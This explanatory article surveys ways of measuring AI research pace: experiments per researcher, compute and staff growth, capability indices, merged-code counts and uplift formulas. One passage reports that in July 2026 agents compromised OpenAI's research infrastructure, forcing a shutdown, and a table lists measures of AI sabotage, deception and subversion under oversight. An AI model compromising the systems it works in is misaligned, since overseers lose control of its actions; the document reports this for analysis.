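# Measuring the pace of AI research: experiments per researcher, training cost, inference cost, release intervals and agent task success

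## How AI research produces better models, and what can be counted along the way

The pace of AI research is the speed at which research work turns into more capable AI systems. Nobody can measure it directly, so forecasters, regulators and AI companies track quantities they can count: how many experiments each researcher runs, how much a training run costs, how much it costs to use a model, how often new models are released, and how often a model completes the tasks people give it. Each of these numbers comes from a particular stage of developing a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

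### From idea to product

A new model begins as a set of ideas for improving on the last one, such as a change to the architecture, cleaner training data, or a different way of rewarding good answers. Researchers cannot tell which ideas will work without testing them, so they run experiments. An experiment here is a run made to test an idea, usually on a model far smaller than the one the company plans to release. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers about their work. They described forming a hypothesis, writing the code, running it, and interpreting the result, often repeating the process because of a bug or a surprise. Six of the eight stressed how much depends on choosing the right hypothesis, though they spend far more time on engineering and debugging. Those interviews predate coding agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps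 using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. The timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the arrival of coding agents in the company's own work to 2025–2026.

Every experiment uses compute. This term means the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or more loosely the chips that do it. Once enough ideas have worked at small scale, the company combines them in a final training run, the large run that produces the model it releases. In the first phase of this run, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. Later phases train the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

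The final training run accounts for a small part of what a company spends on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that it made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The final run's share of the computation actually performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

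After a model is released, people run it to produce answers or actions. This is called inference, and companies usually price it by the token. Researchers also run their newest model to help develop the next one. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

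### Inputs, activity and results

The countable quantities fall into three groups.

| Group | What people count | Typical units |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, chips, staff | Dollars, FLOP, headcount |
| Activity | Experiments, code | Runs per researcher, lines merged per day |
| Results | Efficiency, capability | Compute or price needed to reach a fixed score; index points; share of tasks completed |

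Public figures are easiest to find for inputs such as spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

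Training cost belongs in two rows of the table. The cost of the latest final training run is an input, and it has been rising because the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training a model to a fixed standard is a result, and it falls as methods improve. Training costs can therefore rise by the first measure and fall by the second in the same year. Release intervals don't fit well in any row, because companies decide when to release a finished model partly for commercial reasons.

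Growth in one row may not fully carry through to the next. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so a flat budget buys more compute each year, but researchers' wages have not fallen the way the price of compute has. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits this mix of compute and labor, which makes it hard to say how much real research effort a rising budget represents. More compute also may not lead to more experiments, if each experiment grows along with the models it is meant to inform.

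It also matters which experiments people run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. The number of apples picked rises quickly at first, but it is a poor guide to how picking from the high branches will go. Even a real gain in efficiency can leave capability unchanged. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% gets cheaper to reach every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

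The table also includes a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the effect of model capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the system.

### Amdahl's law

Much of the leakage has a simple arithmetic behind it. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the remaining part allows. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes faster by

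S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose agents do 80% of a research project ten times faster, while the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. A 100-hour project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the agents become ten times faster again, the project takes 20.8 hours, and the overall speed-up rises only to 4.8. It can't exceed 5 however fast the agents become, because waiting and deciding still take 20 hours.

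As Chan and colleagues point out, a company could therefore automate nearly all of its research and see little acceleration, because one activity still depends on people. Automating that activity might then speed up research a great deal while barely changing the automation statistics. In the example, a tenfold speed-up of the remaining 20% raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 10 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern within algorithms. If training needs two processes and AI improves only one, progress comes as a "growth spurt" that stalls once the other process accounts for most of the cost.

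The law assumes a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers with very fast agents would presumably reorganise their work around the agents and drop some of the slow steps. People have long disagreed about how far they could do this.

### Can research labour stand in for compute?

Progress in AI requires both thinking, done by human or artificial workers, and experiments, which run on compute. Those who expect a compute bottleneck argue that machine learning relies on experiments, so past some point extra researchers would only wait for the same chips. They also argue that because ideas get harder to find, each new one will need more experiments than the last.

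Economists put this in a formula with a "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on compute K and labour L, the pace of research is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ expresses how well one input replaces the other. When ρ is below zero they are complements, and if compute stays fixed there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. At ρ = 0 the ceiling disappears. (Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1, with weights 1 − p and p.) Researchers at Epoch AI argued from a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. Tom Davidson, a researcher who thinks AI could greatly accelerate its own development, answered them in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). The value of ρ matters more the further labour grows, as the formula shows when compute stays at its starting level:

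| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 times the pace | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | about 6 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of two or so, and the argument extrapolates from this over many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI might supply smarter and faster ones. His most interesting point is that the scarce input is experiments, and compute matters because it makes them possible. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows too.

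A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better algorithms do not make more of them possible. Davidson replies that these experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, and that algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were the constraint. This is a good argument against a hard bottleneck in the past, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which labour grows a thousandfold and compute does not. Davidson concedes that a bottleneck could well take effect after a few orders of magnitude of progress. A reader's comment beneath the post objects to the formula itself, because the maximum speed-up it gives depends on the starting point chosen. Someone in a world with a single slow researcher could use the same ρ to "prove" that unlimited labour would speed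 up research only a few times, which is absurd given how much faster research now goes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research labour substitute for each other, using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 when the two inputs are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements. Using raw compute, they estimated 2.58, which makes the inputs easy substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models by counting near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate fell to −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but this one is statistically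 indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither figure is very reliable. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a constant third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive and suggest, as a cheap next step, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. Until someone has better data, a count of researchers is hard to interpret without a count of chips, and vice versa. The table above also suggests that today's pace will not settle the question, since a tenfold rise in labour gives nearly the same result under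 all three assumptions.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Capability, the result people care about most, is also hard to count. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A test can also be too hard to separate models. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better.

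A capability index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, and so allow a comparison of A with C, which never sat the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

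score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A statistical fit finds all three at once from the scores alone, with no information about release dates or compute. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

The steeper a benchmark's slope, the sooner models saturate it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The frontier has lately risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, frontier models would cover that range in about two and a half years on WeirdML and about one year on ARC-AGI.

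Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models. A step from 150 to 170 counts as equally large because of the assumed shape of the curve, and nobody has checked that equivalence against anything outside the tests.

A more basic assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they keep the assumption because it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average. Its errors differed by developer and type of test. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images and on which Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore rise or fall on an index depending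 on how many coding tests the index includes. The fit also probably overstates the difficulty of very new tests, because few models do well on them and they provide little information for the estimate.

### What to ask of an indicator

Chan and colleagues examined 14 possible measures of AI research and its automation, and found drawbacks in every one. Their objections and the ones above can be summarized as six questions.

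1. Does it track progress? A score can rise faster than usefulness. About half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would not get past the people who maintain the software, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series from an organisation that evaluates AI models.
2. Is it comparable over time, and between companies? Saturation breaks a series. So does a change in the tools that testers give an agent, and companies draw the line between "research" and other work in different places.
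3. What else moves it? Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI takes over human work, but it also rises with bigger training runs, dearer chips or plain waste.
4. How late does it arrive? Many of the measures record automation that has already happened. Money shows up in a model only after a delay, which is why Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later.
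5. Who can see it? Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data at all on how much of a research budget goes to inference. Outsiders often depend on what a company chooses to publish.
6. How easily can someone game it? Companies can leave out weak results, and test questions can leak into training data. The pressure does not always run towards boasting: a company worried about regulation has reason to understate how much of its research it has automated.

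## Experiments per researcher

The number of experiments each researcher runs seems a natural measure of the pace of research. The fullest public data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September 6 post on how the company's researchers use AI agents. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached the highest level since the series began in January 2025. The company says the increase correlates with the spread of Codex, its coding agent, but notes that its compute supply has also grown significantly since 2025.

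### Agent runtime and inference spending

OpenAI published two other series alongside this one. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every day a person worked. An agent that never stopped would run for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a person's 40, so OpenAI's figure is equivalent to about three-quarters of one continuously running agent per researcher.

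Runtime can also rise or fall without any change in the work done. A faster model lowers it by finishing the same job sooner, and an agent stuck on a bug raises it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) opens by saying that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day its researchers work. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran and made no claim about how much they produced, though Kahn quotes its wording correctly later in the article. He also reports a record for experiments "per researcher", omitting the word "active".

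The third series is spending on inference. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes OpenAI's chart of the median as starting close to zero in February, rising to about $150 by June, staying level into July, and then climbing steeply to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, most of the increase came from one new model within a few weeks. Some of it may also reflect higher prices, because OpenAI values the tokens at what outside customers pay, so switching to a more expensive model raises the figure even if people use the same number of tokens.

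The gap between the median and the 90th percentile also means that a minority of heavy users may account for much of the activity. A tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, so the average must be at least $940, well above the median. The 3.1 agent-workdays are a total for the whole organisation, and the figure for a typical researcher may be very different. OpenAI also cautions that its data cover most but not all agent use because the tools change quickly, so any improvement in coverage would look like growth in use.

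### Who and what OpenAI counts

OpenAI does not say what counts as an experiment. Training the same small model with 50 different learning rates (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model) could count as one experiment or as 50. OpenAI also does not say whether a rerun after a crash counts, whether testing a finished model counts, or whether a run must reach some minimum size. These gaps would matter little for the trend if people kept running experiments the same way, but agents change how experiments are run. An agent may submit 50 separate jobs where a person would have submitted one job with 50 settings.

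The denominator is just as poorly defined. An "active experimenter" is presumably someone who ran at least one experiment in the period. Elsewhere in the post, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The number of active experimenters could therefore be much smaller than the number of researchers, and the two can change at different rates.

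If an organisation has 100 researchers and 40 of them run 10 experiments each, it averages 10 experiments per active experimenter and 4 per researcher. Suppose agents then make experiments easier to set up, and 20 people who had never run any start running 4 each. The organisation now runs 480 experiments instead of 400, and the figure per researcher rises to 4.8, but the figure per active experimenter falls to 8. The figure per active experimenter can also rise when the total number of experiments stays the same. If 10 of the original 40 hand their experiments to the other 30, it rises from 10 to 13.3. OpenAI does not explain whom it credits when an agent launches a run by itself.

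### Taking the ratio apart

Even with perfect definitions, the ratio would mix several causes. It is the product of simple accounting:

experiments per researcher = (experimental compute per researcher) / (compute per experiment)

When a company triples its experimental compute while its research staff grows by half, compute per researcher doubles. If experiments stay the same size, each researcher runs twice as many without becoming more skilled or finding a better method. The table shows the results for other combinations.

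| Experimental compute | Researchers | Compute per experiment | Experiments per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×3 | ×1.5 | unchanged | ×2 |
| ×3 | ×1.5 | ×2 | unchanged |
| ×3 | ×1.5 | halved | ×4 |
| unchanged | ×1.5 | unchanged | down by a third |

OpenAI's caveat about compute is a large one. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common yardstick for AI computing capacity) at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, 4.5 times as many. Its staff grew much more slowly. The post *Trends in economic inputs to AI* uses Epoch AI's data to put OpenAI's staff growth at 1.7 times a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two to three times a year for frontier companies. Compute per employee therefore grew between 1.5 and 2.6 times in 2025. At the same pace from January 2025 to August 2026, it would have grown between two and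 five times.

These figures are rough because they cover all staff and all compute. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to research and development in 2025 than in 2024, so research compute grew somewhat less than the total. Still, extra chips alone could have increased experiments per person several-fold over this period. OpenAI would need to show a rise well beyond that before anyone could credit the agents.

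Agents could produce a real gain even with a fixed supply of chips by keeping the chips busier. Denain and Wu list failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs among the reasons experiments waste compute. If agents cut idle time from 40% of the day to 20%, the same chips would run a third more experiments. OpenAI has some evidence suggesting that agents are reducing these delays. Its researchers now use many more agent tokens for technical help and for monitoring runs than they did in January. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also declined in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Removing these delays should speed up research, but the published series does not separate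 that effect from the effect of new chips.

The size of experiments matters as well. Frontier models keep growing, and a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore count "near-frontier experiments", which they define as

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run is a reliable guide, x is 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3 times a year. If research compute grew at that rate while frontier training runs grew fivefold, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by about a third every year, as long as x stayed the same. A company that counted experiments of a fixed small size would meanwhile report that they had more than tripled. Better extrapolation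 from small runs would be a real advance in method, and it would make small experiments more valuable, but a raw count gives no sign of whether it has happened.

### What an experiment teaches

A count gives every run the same weight, whatever researchers learn from it. Information theory offers a way to see how much this can matter. An experiment with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information. An experiment whose outcome the researcher already predicts with 99% confidence yields on average about 0.08 bits, so it takes twelve of those to match a single experiment of the first kind. (Some of those near-certain results would be very important if they came out the other way, so bits are a crude measure of value too.)

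Agents make it easy to run experiments of low value. When a person has to write the code, submit the job and read the logs, the effort discourages pointless runs. An agent can do all of this overnight, and may run ten slight variations where a person would have thought harder and picked two. The extra runs may still be useful. Repeating an experiment with different random starting points shows how much of a result is due to chance, and averaging four runs halves the random error of a single run. But returns diminish, since halving the error again takes sixteen runs in total. A count of experiments per researcher includes all of these runs equally, regardless of how much each one adds.

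Better research can even lower the number of experiments per researcher. Whitfill and Wu point out that more labour may substitute for a larger number of experiments, because people can choose and design them more carefully. If an agent with excellent judgement told a researcher which seven of ten planned runs to skip, and the researcher left the freed compute unused, experiments per researcher would fall by 70%. In practice researchers would probably find other uses for the compute, and the ratio might not change even though the research had improved a great deal. High-level planning, where agents would use this kind of judgement, still accounts for a minimal share of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produce. That is only weak evidence that agents contribute little to planning, because a good decision may take only a paragraph to write down.

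The ratio also doesn't measure scale. A company that doubles both its researchers and its compute will run twice as many experiments, but the number per researcher stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues account for scale by measuring growth in research effort as the average growth rate of researchers, experimental compute and inference, each weighted by its share of spending. Suppose researchers take a third of a company's budget and experimental compute takes the rest. If the number of researchers doubles and compute quadruples, the company's research effort grows about 3.2 times, while the compute available to each researcher only doubles.

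METR has proposed a measure that doesn't require counting runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", which puts a dollar figure on how cost-effectively agents solve problems. The figure has to cover human labour, compute for experiments and the cost of running the agents. The agents' early results were underwhelming on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A laboratory could apply the same idea to its own research by measuring the total cost of a given improvement, however many experiments it took.

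### The restrictions of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to restrict part of its own research, which created something close to a natural experiment on what limits activity. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that provided containers, isolated environments in which a model can run code, for training. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. Compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

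The second restriction applied only to Astra-class models. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety framework, and the company required staff to run it in higher-security environments. In the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

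These three percentages are enough to work out how the compute was split. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and O the allocation to all others, then

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes O about 2.9 times A. With the total before the restriction set at 100:

| Allocation of chips | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
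| Total | 100 | 98 |

Total activity barely changed, even though more than half of the Astra work had stopped. The simplest explanation is that researchers had other runs waiting for chips. If they had been short of ideas or of time to set up experiments, much of the freed compute would have sat idle. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers reported finding other uses for the compute.

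Interviews with researchers support this reading. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most interviewees said that if AI labour were abundant, the main constraint on progress would be the time it takes to run experiments. One described a backlog of tasks already waiting for compute. If such backlogs are normal, and compute and staff stay fixed, the formula above implies that extra agents can raise the number of experiments only by making them smaller or by leaving chips idle less often.

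The August data cover only one week and one kind of training. Teams may still have been recovering from the July shutdown, in which case the allocation to other models would have risen anyway. Chip allocation also doesn't measure how useful the work was. OpenAI has good reason to keep expensive chips busy, and researchers may have filled them with runs they had earlier judged less worthwhile. If so, the runs that replaced 85% of the compute could have replaced much less than 85% of the value.

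During the July shutdown, OpenAI still had its chips, but reinforcement learning fell sharply because researchers lacked a safe place to run it. Infrastructure and security limited activity for those weeks. Compute seems to be the limit when everything else works, but a stricter security rule can become the limit instead overnight.

Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI does not connect the two events or specify whether the experiment count includes these training runs. But a shift from large models to small ones can raise the count. Suppose an Astra-class run takes five times as much compute as a run on another model. The reallocation in the table would then increase the number of runs by about 12% while total compute fell by 2%, so a safety restriction on the most capable model would appear in the data as faster research.

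### The fourteen measures of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together because any single count has this kind of weakness. Their fourteen measures cover how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people oversee the process, but they do not include experiments per researcher. The last column of the table shows how sensitive they judge the data would be for a company to share.

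| Measure | What it tracks | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Low |
| 2. Team comparisons | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency of models to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Low to moderate |
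| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | High |
| 8. Time allocation | How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects | Moderate to high |
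| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and spread of performance | Moderate to high |
| 12. Compute distribution | Compute used for each research activity | High |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Moderate |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Moderate to high |

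Four of these would help interpret an experiment count. The most direct is compute distribution, which would show how a company divides its compute among pre-training, later training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and service to customers. It would supply the numerator of the formula and show whether internal inference is growing faster than inference for customers. Chan and colleagues regard that pattern as a possible sign of automation that company growth alone would not explain. They suggest that software could label each job when someone submits it to the cluster.

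Headcount would be the denominator. Chan and colleagues want companies to break it down by team and to leave out staff who build products or work in areas such as law and marketing. Changes in headcount could be hard to interpret. Headcount might fall as AI replaces researchers, but it could also hold steady or rise, because AI makes people more valuable as long as some part of the work still depends on them. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how widely performance varies among researchers, since a widening gap could mean that some get far more out of AI than others. OpenAI's figures of $600 and $7,000 show a wide gap in spending, but they don't measure how much more the heavy users achieve.

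Software would track how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens and reporting the share of time that goes to each activity, such as writing code, running experiments or checking AI output. If a company's experiments per researcher doubled while the time spent setting them up and analysing them stayed the same, that would be good evidence that each experiment now takes half as much human work. The software would miss thinking that people do away from the screen, and it could not detect whether an hour of reviewing an agent's code was more tiring than an hour of writing it. Employees may also object to being watched.

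Capital share has the same weakness as the experiment count, because it rises whenever spending on compute outgrows spending on staff. The company in the earlier example triples its compute and increases its staff by half. If it starts with $300 million of compute and $100 million of salaries, and prices and pay stay the same, its capital share rises from 75% to 86% without any automation.

### What outsiders can estimate

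Chan and colleagues recommend that outside researchers begin with compute distribution and headcount. They also rate both as sensitive, so companies may be slow to confirm or correct outsiders' figures. They suggest that outsiders could also write time-tracking software and design surveys, but companies would have to agree to use them. For governments, they suggest confidential reporting of compute distribution and capital share, perhaps with publication of industry-wide totals.

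Headcount is hard to measure. Epoch AI compiles staff numbers from company disclosures and media reports, which appear irregularly. According to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, market research firms often give higher numbers and do not publish their methods. Job advertisements are more up to date. But Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 open positions may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Few of these sources separate researchers from other employees.

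Whitfill and Wu plotted research compute per employee up to 2024 at the four companies they studied. Their headcounts, from the data company PitchBook, include operations and product staff. They assumed a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute, so the series is proportional to training compute per employee.

A cruder estimate is possible for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100 chips for research and development, about half of its total. That would be 870 chips per researcher for a research staff of 1,000, or 290 for a staff of 3,000. The chip count includes final training runs and has a wide margin of error, and the size of the research staff is also uncertain.

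Growth rates are somewhat easier to compare. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Staff is growing by a factor of 3 a year at Anthropic and 1.7 at OpenAI. Compute spending per employee is therefore growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year at Anthropic and 1.8 at OpenAI, even though Anthropic's total compute spending is growing faster. If experiments stayed the same size and each company kept splitting its compute in the same proportions, experiments per researcher would grow faster at OpenAI.

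Public estimates of company spending can also stand in for capital share. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute made up 54% to 62% of total costs at three AI companies and staff less than 25%, so these companies spent at least twice as much on compute as on staff. The compute includes inference for customers, so the ratio within research alone could be quite different. Stock market listings may provide better numbers. Denain and Wu obtained research compute spending for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents the two companies filed to go public, and they expect similar opportunities when OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

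## Code output and estimates of researcher uplift

Code is easier to count than experiments, because the software that stores it records who added which lines and when. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share was a few percent before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

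Outsiders are interested in counts like these mainly as clues to researcher uplift, the ratio of a person's research output with AI to their output without it. Anthropic warns against treating the eightfold rise as a measure of uplift. Lines of code measure quantity over quality, and the company considers the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. It still takes the rise as a sign of acceleration, since it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

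### Reading the code counts

The 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that people are typing 60% more code than they did then, given that one Anthropic employee says they haven't written any for about five months. Much of that 20% is probably Claude's work that the company failed to attribute, or the output of other tools.

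A share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If everyone else's output stayed the same, Claude would have to write 2.25 times as much code to raise its share from 80% to 90%, and 4.75 times as much to reach 95%. Output per engineer has no such ceiling, but its baseline is unclear. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Output was flat through 2024 and rose during 2025, so eight times an average that includes 2025 would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

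The denominator counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average can change when occasional contributors join or drop out, as with OpenAI's active experimenters. The eightfold figure is also a mean, despite the word "typical", so a few people running many agents could account for much of it.

Code output has also surged outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Programmers' productivity probably did not rise fourteenfold over the same period.

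Some of the new code is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would almost certainly not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of research labour would greatly exaggerate their value.

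### Speed, value and output

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this problem with a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two tasks, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

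The amount of code has doubled, from four pull requests a day to eight, while the number of documents has stayed at four. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that each is worth more when the other is plentiful, value has risen from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

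METR also gives a case in which pull requests become five times faster. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to a speedup of eight times.

| What someone measures | Code 2 times faster | 5 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Speed on the tasks people do now | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Value of the work | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Speed on the tasks people did before AI | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

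All four rows describe the same engineer. The speedup on the old tasks understates the gain in value because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quick. The speedup on the new tasks overstates the gain because the engineer would have skipped many of them without AI. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". The order of the last three rows assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps them with each task. METR warns that the order could reverse if they misjudge this badly enough.

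### Kwa's argument from eightfold code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's figure in July 2026, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. He stresses that the conclusion is his own and that some colleagues disagree. He starts from a standard economic formula for research output:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1 − β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output. The quantity of code is q_n, and q_o is the quantity of everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The exponent β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. Uplift, U, is Y with AI divided by Y without it, and M is the factor by which code output has grown. Kwa cautiously assumes that AI does nothing for non-coding work, so q_o stays the same and cancels out, leaving

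U = M^β

If researchers spend half their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, the uplift U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 (the value row of the table above). This means AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.8 times faster at everything. Hiring 2.8 times as many people would usually help less, because they have to coordinate.

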